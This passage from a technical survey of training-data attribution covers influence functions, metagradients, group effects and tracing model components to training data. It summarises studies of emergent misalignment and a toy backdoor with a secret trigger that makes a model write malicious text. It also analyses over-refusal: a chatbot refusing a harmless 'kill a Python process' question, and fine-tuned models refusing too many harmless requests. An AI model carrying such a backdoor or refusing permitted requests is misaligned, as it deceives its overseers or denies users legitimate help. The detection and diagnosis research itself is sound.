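With thousands of queries, even a sketch needs too many replays, and the approximate methods become more practical because they can reuse the training gradients for every query. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) kept compressed gradients for hundreds of queries in memory and computed each training gradient once for all of them. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) stored the training gradients instead.

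Another option is to approximate J itself. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) does this by storing a reusable list of numbers for each training example, as in the method that Deng and colleagues tested. Multiplying this list by a query's gradient gives the score, so a new query takes almost no time. In the two-example model, the paper's approximation of the Hessian gives 0.56 for a, instead of 0.625, and the correct −0.125 for b.

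Chen and colleagues compared their methods only with other ways of choosing what to replay, so it's hard to say when a sketch beats approximate methods. On CIFAR-10, the best approximate method in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests had an LDS of 0.25 and took about as long as 20 to 100 replays. SPELL scored higher with 50 to 100 replays, although the training recipes differed. The case for a small sketch is weaker for language models. In Quirke and colleagues' tests, SOURCE reached an LDS of 0.39 on GPT-2 using a few checkpoints, while SPELL needed 50 replays to reach the same value on TinyStories. The models and datasets differed, so this comparison is rough.

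We also can't expect a sketch to predict retraining better than the exact scores it approximates. For the full training run that Lee and colleagues studied, even the exact scores did no better than chance, so a sketch of them would have been wasted effort. It's therefore worth replaying a few queries individually and checking their scores against retrained models before computing a sketch. The same retrained models can later be used to test the sketch on all the other queries.

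## Groups of examples and second derivatives

Investigators often want to know the effect of a group of examples, such as every article from one newspaper. They usually estimate it by adding up the examples' individual scores, but the sum leaves out how the effect of removing one example can depend on which others remain.

Suppose a chatbot learned a helpline number from two identical documents. It gets the number wrong 1% of the time when trained on both copies, 10% of the time when trained on one, and always when trained on neither. If w is the total weight of the two copies, the probability of a right answer is 1 − 0.1^w. At w = 2, the metagradient for each copy is 0.023.

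| Removed | Change predicted from the scores | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | −0.023 | −0.09 |
| Both copies | −0.046 | −0.99 |

Each copy looks unimportant because the other remains. Retraining without each copy in turn would also mislead us, since the two actual effects add up to only −0.18.

The sum can also be too large. Suppose a question needs one fact from each of two documents, and the probability of a right answer is the product of their weights. Each document then scores 1, so the predicted drop in probability from removing both is an impossible 2, while the actual drop is 1.

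Adding up the scores of individual examples remains popular because it is convenient. As *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains, we can find the highest-scoring group of any size just by ranking the examples by score, but adding scores ignores all interactions between examples.

### The two-example model in full

The first training step takes θ to 0.5w_a. Substituting this into the second step gives the final parameter for any pair of weights:

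θ = w_a − 0.125w_a² − 0.125w_a w_b.

The scores of 0.625 and −0.125 are the slopes of this formula when both weights are 1. Its second derivatives are how fast each score changes as a weight changes:

| | Per unit of a's weight | Per unit of b's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Change in a's score | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Change in b's score | −0.125 | 0 |

We predict the effect of removing a group by subtracting the members' scores as before, then adding half the sum of the second derivatives among the members. For a and b, we add half the sum of the table's four entries.

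| Removed | From the scores | From the second derivatives | Total | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.625 | −0.125 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| b | +0.125 | 0 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| Both | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

The totals are exact because the formula for θ contains no cubic or higher terms. Half of the missing −0.25 comes from a alone and half from the interaction between a and b. Example b can only lower the prediction after a has raised it, so once a is removed, removing b has no effect.

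Second derivatives don't always fix the problem. For the helpline documents they add −0.106, which brings the prediction for removing both copies to −0.15, still far from −0.99. The correction assumes the scores change at a steady rate as the weights fall, but these scores grow a hundredfold between two copies and none.

These are second derivatives with respect to the data weights, so they are separate from the Hessian, which a metagradient already takes into account. In the two-example model the Hessian is the single number 2, while the table of data-weight derivatives has four entries. A metagradient contains no information about how the scores change with the data weights.

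### Right order, wrong size

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how well summed scores predict the effect of removing a group. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss has a single minimum, so the inverse-Hessian influence function applies. On each of five datasets they removed 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They deliberately made the effects of many groups hard to predict by choosing examples that had similar features or that all had high scores for the same query.

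The predicted and actual effects had rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but the predictions were usually too small. The exceptions were groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example.

The predictions are too small because the influence function divides by the curvature of the whole training set, although removing a group also removes the curvature that came from it. The remaining loss is flatter, so the parameters move further than predicted. For a group of identical copies, Koh and colleagues derive a simple correction:

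actual effect ≈ predicted effect / (1 − c),

where c is the copies' share of the curvature in the direction they push the parameters. If we train the two-example model all the way to its minimum, a accounts for half of the curvature. The influence function predicts a change of −0.5 when we remove a, and the correction doubles this to −1, which is what retraining gives.

The ranking stays correct if c is similar across groups, but it can be wrong otherwise. For example, a group with a predicted effect of 3 and a c of 10% has an actual effect of about 3.3, while one with a predicted effect of 2 and a c of 50% has an actual effect of 4. Koh and colleagues also constructed artificial data in which the influence function gave the opposite sign to a more accurate estimate. They couldn't explain why the influence function's estimates were so much better on real datasets, and left neural networks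 to later work.

### Two sources of curvature

The measurement f is φ(A(w)), so it can respond nonlinearly to the data weights in two ways. The chain rule separates them:

∂²f/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = uᵢᵀ H_φ uⱼ + ∇φ · ∂²θ/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ.

Here uᵢ is the change in the final parameters per unit of weight on example i, and H_φ contains the second derivatives of the measurement with respect to the parameters. The first term comes from the curvature of the measurement, and the second from the curvature in how the parameters respond to the weights. In the two-example model the measurement is θ itself, which has no curvature, so the missing −0.25 comes entirely from the second term.

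Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, estimate how a model's parameters respond to removing a group of training examples. Their second-order correction compares the group's average curvature with that of the whole training set, and requires only one more Hessian-vector product than the first-order estimate. In tests on logistic regression for handwritten digits, the correction improved the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining by more than 55% when they removed half of the training data. The gain was small for small random groups, but at least 15% for groups of any size drawn from a single class.

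In a neural network with two hidden layers, neither the first-order nor the second-order estimates correlated significantly with the retraining results. The derivation of the second-order correction assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that its third derivatives are small, and the first assumption fails for such a network.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the curvature of the measurement. If the measurement is a loss, the interaction between two examples is positive when they change the model in similar ways, which makes them redundant. Heo and colleagues prove that in logistic regression, similar inputs are redundant if they have the same label and complement each other if they have different labels. The second result makes sense because a classifier needs similar inputs from both classes to learn where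 the boundary lies.

Heo and colleagues tested the method on six combinations of dataset and model, including a ResNet-9. For each, they removed groups of similar examples, retrained from scratch and measured the average test loss. The interaction term gave the highest rank correlation in all six settings, improving on the plain sum by up to 0.67. Also adding Basu and colleagues' correction made little difference in some settings and substantially worsened the results in others. Heo and colleagues explain this by noting that a neural network's parameters may not respond smoothly to the data weights, which is the problem that metasmoothness measures.

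The two-example model shows what their method leaves out. For a query with x = 1 and correct answer 2, removing both examples raises the loss by 1.22.

| Estimate | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 0.63 |
| Adding the measurement's curvature | 0.75 |
| Adding the parameters' response instead | 0.94 |
| Adding both | 1.06 |

Here the parameters' response matters more than the measurement's curvature. So the results of Heo and colleagues suggest that existing estimates of this response are too unstable to help, but they don't establish that the response is small in neural networks.

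Heo and colleagues also used their method to select data for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. For each of seven tasks, they chose 13,534 of about 270,000 instructions. The average result was 66.9 for the interaction-aware method, 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for choosing the instructions with the highest individual scores. The last method differs from the first only in lacking the interaction term, so comparing the two isolates the term's effect.

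A smaller experiment suggests why individual scores did worse than chance. When Heo and colleagues used them to select a few hundred handwritten digits, most came from only a few classes. The interaction-aware method did best on five of the seven language tasks, but not on school mathematics, where it scored 52.7% and two methods that simply looked for instructions resembling the target task scored about 58%.

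### Dividing the credit at each step

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, divides a team's result among its members. It averages how much each member adds to every possible group of the others. Applying this to training data normally requires a great many training runs. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by calculating each example's value separately at every training step and adding up the results. The values for a step are based on how much the loss on a query would have changed if the update had used only some of the examples in the batch.

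They approximate this change to second order, which gives example z the value

−η ∇ℓ · g_z + (η²/2) · g_zᵀ H_ℓ (Σⱼ gⱼ).

Here η is the learning rate, ∇ℓ and H_ℓ are the first and second derivatives of the query's loss with respect to the parameters, and the g's are the gradients of the examples in the batch. The first term is the same as TracIn's. The second, a gradient-Hessian-gradient product, measures how much z overlaps with the rest of the batch. If the batch contains several copies of a helpful example, this term lowers the value of each one.

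For the same query in the two-example model, the loss fell from 2 to 0.78 during training, a change of −1.22:

| | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First term only | −1.56 | 0.19 | −1.38 |
| Both terms | −1.39 | 0.17 | −1.22 |

With the second term, the values add up to the actual change.

Computing a separate gradient for every example would be slow, so Wang and colleagues extract the products from the backward passes. The first-order version takes hardly longer than normal training. The second-order version needs an extra backward pass at each step and takes about twice as long as normal training.

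The second term made little practical difference in their experiments with GPT-2. They took a new text on a similar topic to one of the training texts and tried to find that training text among about 320,000 candidates. It ranked 146th on average with the first-order values and 142nd with the second-order ones. Removing the texts with negative values reduced the training needed to reach a given loss by about 25% with either version. This is unsurprising, because a single step changes the model so little that the first-order version already estimates the change in loss to within 10%.

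The method also can't predict the effect of removing a group from the whole run. It starts every step from the original run's parameters, and the interaction term only connects examples in the same batch. If the two helpline documents appeared 1,000 steps apart, the term would not include their overlap. The fast calculation worked only for plain gradient descent, although *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) derives a first-order version for Adam.

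### Predicting any deletion

Gunn, whose forward-mode shortcut Chen and colleagues use in their sketches, goes beyond second order. His scheme does most of its computation before anyone chooses which examples to delete or which behaviour to measure. In theory, it can predict the result of a small deletion to any desired accuracy, given enough computation. A sum of scores can't, because it ignores interactions between examples, and more computation doesn't remove that error.

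Storing every derivative would be impossible, since even the third-order ones number about n³ for n examples. Gunn uses random directions instead:

1. Choose a random direction in which to change the data weights, with one complex number for each training example.
2. Train the model once while tracking how the parameters respond to a movement in that direction, up to some order s. Forward mode does this by replacing each parameter with a short polynomial.
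3. Repeat this for many directions and store the final polynomials.
4. To predict a deletion, apply the measurement to each stored result, weight it by how closely its direction matches the deletion, and combine the estimates for each order.

The directions have to be complex because no choice of random real directions makes the estimates correct on average beyond first order.

The guarantee assumes what Gunn calls stability. In its simplest form, stability requires the overall size of the derivatives to shrink faster than exponentially as their order increases. This condition is stronger than metasmoothness, which concerns only how much the first derivatives change. The error bound grows with the number of deleted examples, at a rate that depends on how stable the training is.

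The number of directions, and so the number of training runs, grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. With the constants in Gunn's proof, an error setting of 0.1 and a 1% chance of failure would require around 80,000 directions. Proofs of this kind usually overestimate the number needed, but the guarantee is still far from practical use with large models.

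Gunn tested the idea only on microgpt, a tiny language model trained for 1,000 steps on a list of names. He first made its training smoother by changing a constant in Adam and replacing an activation function with a sharp corner. The derivatives then shrank quickly enough to satisfy the assumption. Using 500 directions, he predicted how removing the 18 training names containing an "x" would change the loss on the name "max". The higher-order predictions were more accurate than the first-order one.

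This is a proof of concept, and Gunn describes his experiments as "extremely minimal". He didn't study how stability changes with the size of the model or dataset. The scheme took 500 training runs to predict the effect of this one deletion, which a single retraining run would have shown, so it makes sense only if someone expects to ask about a great many deletions for the same model.

### When second derivatives are worth computing

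A training set of n examples has about n²/2 pairs, which is 1.25 billion for 50,000 images and 500 billion for a million documents. Computing every interaction is therefore rarely feasible.

We can estimate a single row of the table by lowering one example's weight by 1%, retraining, computing the metagradient again and seeing how all the scores have changed. This takes about twice the computation of a single metagradient. In the two-example model, lowering a's weight to 0.99 changes a's score from 0.625 to 0.6275 and b's from −0.125 to −0.12375, as predicted from the second derivatives. For the helpline documents, lowering the weight of one copy would raise the other's score by about 2%, showing that one can substitute for the other. The same approach works for a whole group if we lower all its weights together.

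However, someone who only wants to know the effect of one group should retrain without it, which takes less computation than a metagradient. The retraining should match the decision being considered. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out that removing a document and replacing part of the training mixture are different changes, so an estimate for one doesn't automatically apply to the other. A developer who drops a newspaper's articles will often replace them with other text, which has its own effects.

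Second derivatives are most useful when there are too many possible groups to retrain without each one, as in data selection. Heo and colleagues avoid computing every pair by building the group one example at a time. They keep a running total of the chosen examples' effects and compare each remaining candidate with that total. The Llama experiment then needs at most about 3.7 billion comparisons, instead of 36 billion pairs. For small random groups, adding up the scores is often good enough, as the LDS results showed, because the members rarely overlap much and interactions matter less. For near-copies, the simplest precaution is to find them before computing scores and treat each set as a single example with one shared weight. The shared score will still understate the effect of removing the whole set, but a single retraining run can measure that effect directly.

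## Tracing internal components to training data

A metagradient can explain both a network's output and its internal components, because the measurement being differentiated only has to be a smooth function of the parameters. Researchers have found components in language models with recognisable functions, such as copying a name from earlier in a text. Finding the training data behind such a component could show why the model developed it, and how to encourage or prevent it in future training.

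### Measuring a component

Three kinds of component come up most often:

- An attention head lets a language model use information from earlier tokens. For each token, it divides a total attention of 1 among the tokens up to that point and copies information from them in those proportions. If a head's job is to find the previous token, we can measure the average attention it gives to that token.
- A neuron is a single number computed inside a layer. We can measure its activation, which is the value it takes on a chosen set of inputs.
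- A feature is a direction among a layer's activations. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds the layer's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is a feature, and we can measure how strongly it is present on a chosen set of texts.

The backward pass through training starts from the gradient of the head's score or the neuron's activation instead of the gradient of a loss, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

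Many neurons output exactly zero on most inputs and have zero gradient there. If the measurement is such a neuron's output on those inputs, every training example scores zero, even if a larger change to the data would have activated the neuron. A measurement on one attention head is tied to the head's position in the network rather than its function. If a change to the data makes a neighbouring head take over the copying, the measurement falls although the model copies as well as before. Features have a similar problem, because the dictionary describes one particular model and a retrained model may need a different dictionary.

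### Two questions about a component

We can ask which data formed a component, or what the model would have done if that component had stayed untrained. For the data question, the measurement is taken on the component and the metaparameters are the data weights. For the other question, the measurement is the model's behaviour, and the metaparameter is a factor c on the component's own updates:

component(new) = component − c · (its normal step).

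Setting c = 1 gives normal training, and c = 0 leaves the component at its starting values. With Adam, c has to multiply the final update rather than the gradient, because Adam divides by the gradient's typical size, which would cancel c.

Freezing a component during training is different from deleting it from a finished model, which is the usual test in interpretability research. We can see the difference by splitting the two-example model's parameter θ into two components, u and v, so that the prediction is (u + v)x. Both start at 0 and have a learning rate of 0.125, so their sum moves exactly as θ did.

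| Prediction at x = 1 | After 2 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 0.75 | 1.000 |
| v deleted after training | 0.375 | 0.500 |
| v frozen at 0 during training | 0.4375 | 0.997 |

Deleting v always halves the prediction. Freezing v reduces the prediction by less because u then learns more, and after 20 steps u compensates almost completely. After two steps, the metagradient with respect to c is 0.25, so the estimated fall in the prediction from freezing v is 0.25. The actual fall is 0.3125.

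Since u is always half of θ, its scores are also half of θ's, or 0.3125 for example a and −0.0625 for example b. These scores measure how each example affected u, but not whether u was necessary for the model's behaviour.

*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) looked for the training examples that mattered for learning a concept in a network's hidden layers. Three studies from 2026 trace the internals of language models to training data. All three use approximations instead of differentiating through the whole training run.

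### Mechanistic Data Attribution

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) traces induction heads to their training data. An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If a story has mentioned "Marta Okafor" and "Marta" comes up again, the head attends to the token after the earlier "Marta" and raises the probability of "Okafor". Many researchers think these heads are important for in-context learning, a model's ability to use what is in its prompt. The study also covers previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one and can supply information that induction heads need.

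The method has four stages:

1. Find the head and the period in which it forms. The researchers feed the model random sequences of 8 to 20 tokens, each repeated once. They measure how much attention a head gives, from each token in the second copy, to the token that should come next according to the first copy. This induction score starts at about 0.1, and the period ends when it reaches 0.4 to 0.5.
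2. Define the measurement f. For an induction head, f is how much the head's output directly adds to the raw score of the correct next token, again on random repeated sequences. For a previous-token head, f is the average attention to the preceding token.
3. Restrict the gradients to the head's own parameters. A head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine where it attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. Induction heads use all four, and previous-token heads only the query and key matrices.
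4. Score every training text from that period with the inverse-Hessian influence function, using f as the measurement and EK-FAC to approximate the Hessian within the head. The query and key matrices share one block of the Hessian because they act together. The value and output matrices have separate blocks, and the blocks' scores add up.

A positive score means that more weight on the text should strengthen the head.

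The experiments used the four smallest Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters. Chen, Luo and Pan retrained them from scratch with the official settings and data order to save more checkpoints. In the smallest model, the induction head formed between steps 1,000 and 1,999, and they scored all 1,024,000 texts from those steps. For the larger models, they scored the texts from the first 800 to 1,200 steps.

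The influence function assumes that training has settled at a minimum, but Chen, Luo and Pan deliberately apply it to the period when the head is changing fastest. They also restrict the gradients to one head, which leaves out indirect effects. A text that builds a previous-token head may help an induction head that depends on it, but the method doesn't count that help. They made this choice because including the whole path would make it hard to tell which of the two heads a text had affected. An exact metagradient of the same measurement would include every path.

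### The data behind induction heads

The highest-scoring texts were full of repetition. They included XML files with long encoded strings, LaTeX source, program code, database rows and gibberish that repeated the same few letters. This makes sense because copying from earlier in the text lowers the loss most when the text repeats itself. The top 10% of texts accounted for up to half the total positive influence.

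Texts that scored highly for one induction head usually scored highly for others too. The researchers took the 100,000 highest-scoring texts for one such head in the smallest model and scored them for every other head. The scores were roughly ten times higher for induction heads than for most other heads. The method therefore found texts relevant to a particular kind of computation, not just texts with large gradients throughout the model.

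The scores were tested by retraining the models. One set of runs removed up to about 10% of the texts, those with the highest scores, by ignoring their gradients. Another set inserted extra copies of these texts, at step 900 for the smallest model's induction head. Control runs removed or repeated the same number of random texts. For both kinds of head and all four model sizes, removing high-scoring texts weakened or delayed the head, and repeating them made it form sooner. The random changes had little effect.

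These results are published as training curves, without a table of effect sizes. The curves show that the heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the chosen texts. The texts changed how quickly the head formed, but the model could also learn copying from ordinary data. Even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the texts during the period, the induction score still rose. Deleting the top-scoring documents therefore wouldn't stop a model from developing an induction head.

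Chen, Luo and Pan tested whether a simple rule, such as "choose texts that repeat themselves", would work as well as their scores. They built a control set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, also matched for source type and predictability. The texts chosen by their scores strengthened the head more than the control set did. Texts chosen by measuring only the head's attention, and not what it copies, worked less well than those chosen with the full measurement.

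Matlin and colleagues warn that a model may not depend on the readable pattern in its high-scoring data. Chen, Luo and Pan tested their pattern by generating new data from it. They gave the 2,000 highest-scoring texts for the smallest model to the language model DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 templates and wrote programs to generate texts from them. The researchers then added these synthetic texts to the training of all four models. The table gives the induction score at the end of the period.

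| Model | Ordinary training | With synthetic texts | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 0.432 | 0.485 | +12% |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 | +11% |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 | +16% |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 | +10% |
| 160 million, with templates from its own data | 0.508 | 0.521 | +3% |

The synthetic texts keep the structure of the originals and discard most of their content, so this is good evidence that structure matters. Templates from the smallest model worked better on the largest model than templates from the largest model's own high-scoring data. A developer might therefore be able to do the attribution on a small model and use the results on a bigger one, although the largest model here is tiny by current standards.

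### Induction heads and in-context learning

Chen, Luo and Pan used the same retraining runs to test whether induction heads drive in-context learning. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the first 50. This difference becomes more negative as the model makes better use of the earlier text. Removing the high-scoring texts weakened both the induction heads and in-context learning, and repeating them strengthened both. Again, the size of the effect appears only in plots.

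They call this direct causal evidence that the heads support in-context learning, though they acknowledge that a hidden common cause is possible. The experiment shows that the data affect both the heads and in-context learning. But any use of earlier context helps predict repetitive text, so training on it could improve in-context learning without involving these heads. A better test would be to repeat the same texts while holding the induction heads at c = 0. If in-context learning improved just as much, the heads couldn't be the reason.

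That test would have to freeze all the induction heads together, because other heads can take over from a frozen one. In the smallest model, changing the data moved the heads' scores by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads became much weaker and others stronger, and one lost 0.26 of its induction score. Measuring that head alone would suggest that the data had damaged the model's copying. Summing the scores of all the induction heads would be safer, at least in larger models.

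### Attributing a direction with a meaning

Mechanistic Data Attribution needs a component whose job is already well understood. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start with a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, such as being "evil" or sycophantic. For a direction v and a layer's activations a(x) on an input x, the measurement is

f(x) = v · a(x).

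They put the gradient of this number into the influence formula and used EK-FAC to approximate the curvature. They wanted to find the data behind a general trait, and the usual measurement, the loss on a particular answer, tends to pick out training texts that share the answer's wording.

They tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as dangerous medical advice, makes it behave badly in other areas. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, covering extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to school mathematics. Half of each dataset was harmless. They scored the training examples using some of the fine-tuned model's most evil answers as inputs, then removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples and retrained. Another language model rated how evil the retrained models were.

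For the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Removing the highest-scoring examples made the model less evil, and training on only the top 10–20% could make it more evil than training on the whole dataset. Training on all the insecure code gave an evil rating near 1 out of 100, while training on only the selected examples gave a rating about ten times higher.

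Kowal and colleagues also show how much of the calculation can be dropped:

1. Replace the inverse Hessian with the identity. The score becomes a product of the direction v, two Jacobians that describe how the activations respond to the parameters, and the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations.
2. Replace the product of the Jacobians with the identity too. This leaves v multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations.
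3. Replace that gradient with the difference between the activations on the training answer and those on the model's own answer to the same prompt. This is called projection difference.
4. Leave out the model's own answer. The score is now v · a(training example), called the vector filter.

| Method | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
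| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The times for the slower two methods don't include computing the inverse Hessian, which takes further time and memory.

The vector filter, the last stage, leaves training out of the formula and measures only how strongly the model represents a text as evil before fine-tuning. This worked well for opinions and medical advice, where the bad examples resemble the behaviour they cause, but it sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, even if training on many of them makes a model evil. The mathematics dataset therefore best shows why attribution has to model the effect of training instead of looking for similar data.

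Filtering by resemblance was enough on a dataset of real conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part of OpenAssistant raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training only on the 5% of conversations that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil rating of 0.8. That may satisfy developers who want to clean a dataset, although the filter can't identify which conversations made the original model worse.

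Measuring a direction can also help when nobody knows what behaviour to look for. In a toy experiment, Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce malicious text whenever a secret trigger appeared. They compared the model's features before and after this training, using a variant of the sparse autoencoder that can match features across models. They then used the features that seemed new as targets for attribution. The scores separated training examples containing the trigger from harmless ones with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. An investigator using ordinary queries would have had to find the trigger first.

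### Attributing a policy built from features

A decision such as whether to refuse a request usually depends on many features. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, summarise the decision in a simple formula and attribute changes in the formula to training data. They studied refusals by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. From the 12,288 features of a sparse autoencoder, they kept 75 that responded differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a weighted sum of these features to the log-probability that the model's answer begins with "I can't". The weights are

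W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where X contains the features' values on each prompt, Y contains the log-probabilities, and λ keeps the weights small. They call this list of 75 weights a symbolic policy.

Next they took 200 fine-tuning examples, 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 harmless requests with helpful answers. For each example, they simulated one gradient step from the original model and calculated how W would change. W can change because the features respond differently to the prompts, or because the model becomes more or less likely to refuse with the features unchanged. Separating these two effects is the method's main advantage over a single influence score. One feature detects requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups. Harmful and harmless examples changed its response about equally, but the harmful ones had more effect on its weight because they raised the probability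 of refusal more.

The method also reveals side effects of individual training examples. One example paired a request for a story about murdering a warthog with a refusal. As intended, it shifted the weight of a feature for violent scenes towards refusal. But it also shifted the weight for demeaning requests about protected groups towards refusal, and the weight for copyright permission requests towards compliance.

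These results concern the fitted formula, which describes the model's behaviour only roughly. On a balanced set of harmful prompts, it correctly predicted whether the model would refuse in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it was right in 69.6% of cases, but always predicting the more common outcome would have been right in 68.0%. A single gradient step also leaves out everything that happens afterwards, including the interactions with other examples that a metagradient would account for.

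Habibi and colleagues used the scores to remove examples that mainly affected the wrong features, then fine-tuned again. One version removed examples automatically, and another had a person review the flagged ones. An AI judge checked the models' answers to 200 prompts. A separate measure used the probability of "I can't" on 5,000 prompts.

| Model | Correct according to the judge | Probability-based accuracy |
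|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 81.2% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 84.3% |
| Automatic removal | 80.0% | 84.2% |
| Removal after human review | 84.0% | 86.7% |

The automatic filter improved the result by only half a percentage point, or one prompt out of 200. Human review improved it by nine prompts, although the judge still preferred the original model because fine-tuning had made the others refuse too many harmless requests. The experiment used one random seed and had no control that removed the same number of examples at random. The method may help people choose which examples to review, but there is little evidence yet that its scores predict the results of training.

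### Following components during training

Other methods watch components during the run itself without asking how a different run would have gone. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced loss change allocation, which divides the change in training loss among the parameters. At each step, a parameter's share is approximately

(slope of the full training loss for that parameter) × (distance the parameter moved).

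A negative share means that the parameter helped lower the loss. Because the slope changes during the step, Lan and colleagues average its values at the start, middle and end, giving the middle four times the weight of each of the others. The shares then add up almost exactly to the real change in loss, and we can total them for a neuron, a layer or a stretch of training.

The researchers found that training small image classifiers was surprisingly noisy. At a typical step, only 50–58% of the parameters that affected the loss lowered it, and most individual parameters alternated between lowering and raising it. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the first and last layers raised the loss over the whole run. The researchers hypothesise that these layers lagged slightly behind the others as the parameters swung back and forth.

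Loss change allocation, like TracIn and unlike a metagradient, divides up a change that happened, but it can't predict the outcome of a different run. In the model with components u and v, the total loss falls from 2 to 1.06, and the method credits each component with half of that fall, about 0.47. But freezing v would raise the final loss by only 0.25, because u would partly replace v.

Lan and colleagues saw the same difference when they froze layers of the ResNet. Freezing the first layer at its random starting values stopped it from raising the loss, but the neighbouring layers then reduced the loss less, and the network did no better overall. Freezing the last layer improved the result. The two layers had looked alike in the accounts, and only retraining showed that the network did better with the last layer frozen. A metagradient with respect to c could estimate such effects for every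 layer in one replay, although the estimate may be inaccurate for a change as large as going from c = 1 to c = 0.

A more detailed record would include how far each training example moved each parameter. If a neuron's weights made unusually large jumps whenever a text mentioned football, we might guess that the neuron deals with sport, and then test the guess by deleting the neuron. This can suggest components that nobody has thought to measure, whereas computing a metagradient requires choosing what to measure first. But later steps may undo a large jump, and the record would take up about 400 terabytes for a model with 100 million parameters and a million training examples. Keeping only the largest jumps makes storage manageable but could miss effects that build up from many small ones.

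An example's influence can also change as the model develops. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) predicts that influence can change sign, or peak sharply when the model moves from one stage of learning to the next. The evidence comes from a toy model that learns a hierarchy of categories, and from language models in which the influence between tokens changed around known stages of development.

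Even in the two-example model, an example's effect can change sign during training. If θ starts at −1, the effect of b's weight on the prediction is 0.25 after one step, 0.125 after two and −0.0625 after three. At first b pulls the prediction up towards 0, but once a has pulled it above 0, b pulls it down. A metagradient for the end of training gives only the last of these numbers. We could compute one for each of several stopping points, but each would need a separate replay.

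For induction heads, Chen, Luo and Pan found that the high-scoring texts were spread evenly over the period in which the head formed, with no cluster when the head's own score rose sharply. When they replaced the high-scoring texts from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from earlier or later in training, the replacements also worked better than random texts. A sudden change in a component therefore doesn't imply that the model has just been trained on unusual data. Here, the head seems to have formed once the model had been trained on enough ordinary repetition.

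## What the scores explain and what they leave out

A score only describes how one measurement responds to the weight of a whole training example. Even a high score doesn't show which part of the example mattered or what the model learned from it.

### Reading a ranked list

Suppose a chatbot refuses to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", a harmless question about stopping a program. The developer measures the log-probability of the opening "I'm sorry, but I can't" minus that of "You can use", and computes the metagradient with respect to the weights of the fine-tuning examples. These invented examples come top:

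| Rank | Training example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuses to explain how to kill a neighbour's dog | 0.031 |
| 2 | Refuses to write a virus in Python | 0.027 |
| 3 | "I'm sorry, but I can't open attachments" | 0.024 |
| 4 | Refuses to explain how to kill weeds | 0.022 |
| 5 | Explains how to close a frozen window, beginning "First, save your work" | 0.019 |

The scores are compatible with all of the following explanations. Examples 1 and 4 suggest that the model learned to refuse any request containing "kill". But if all four refusals open with the same apology, it may just have learned to begin answers that way. Example 2 suggests caution about programming. Example 4 is a labelling mistake, so careless annotators may be to blame. Example 5 is a helpful answer, and may be on the list only because training on it makes "You can use" a less likely opening.

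Scoring individual tokens narrows the search, but a token's score measures only the effect of training the model to predict that token, not the effect of deleting the word, which also serves as context for later words. Fine-tuning often computes the loss only on the reply, so the word "kill" in a user's request would get no score, even if it determined what the model learned from the refusal.

A better test is for the developer to change the query to "How do I stop a Python process?" and compute a second metagradient, which takes one more replay. If the same refusals rank highest with similar scores, the word "kill" probably isn't the reason.

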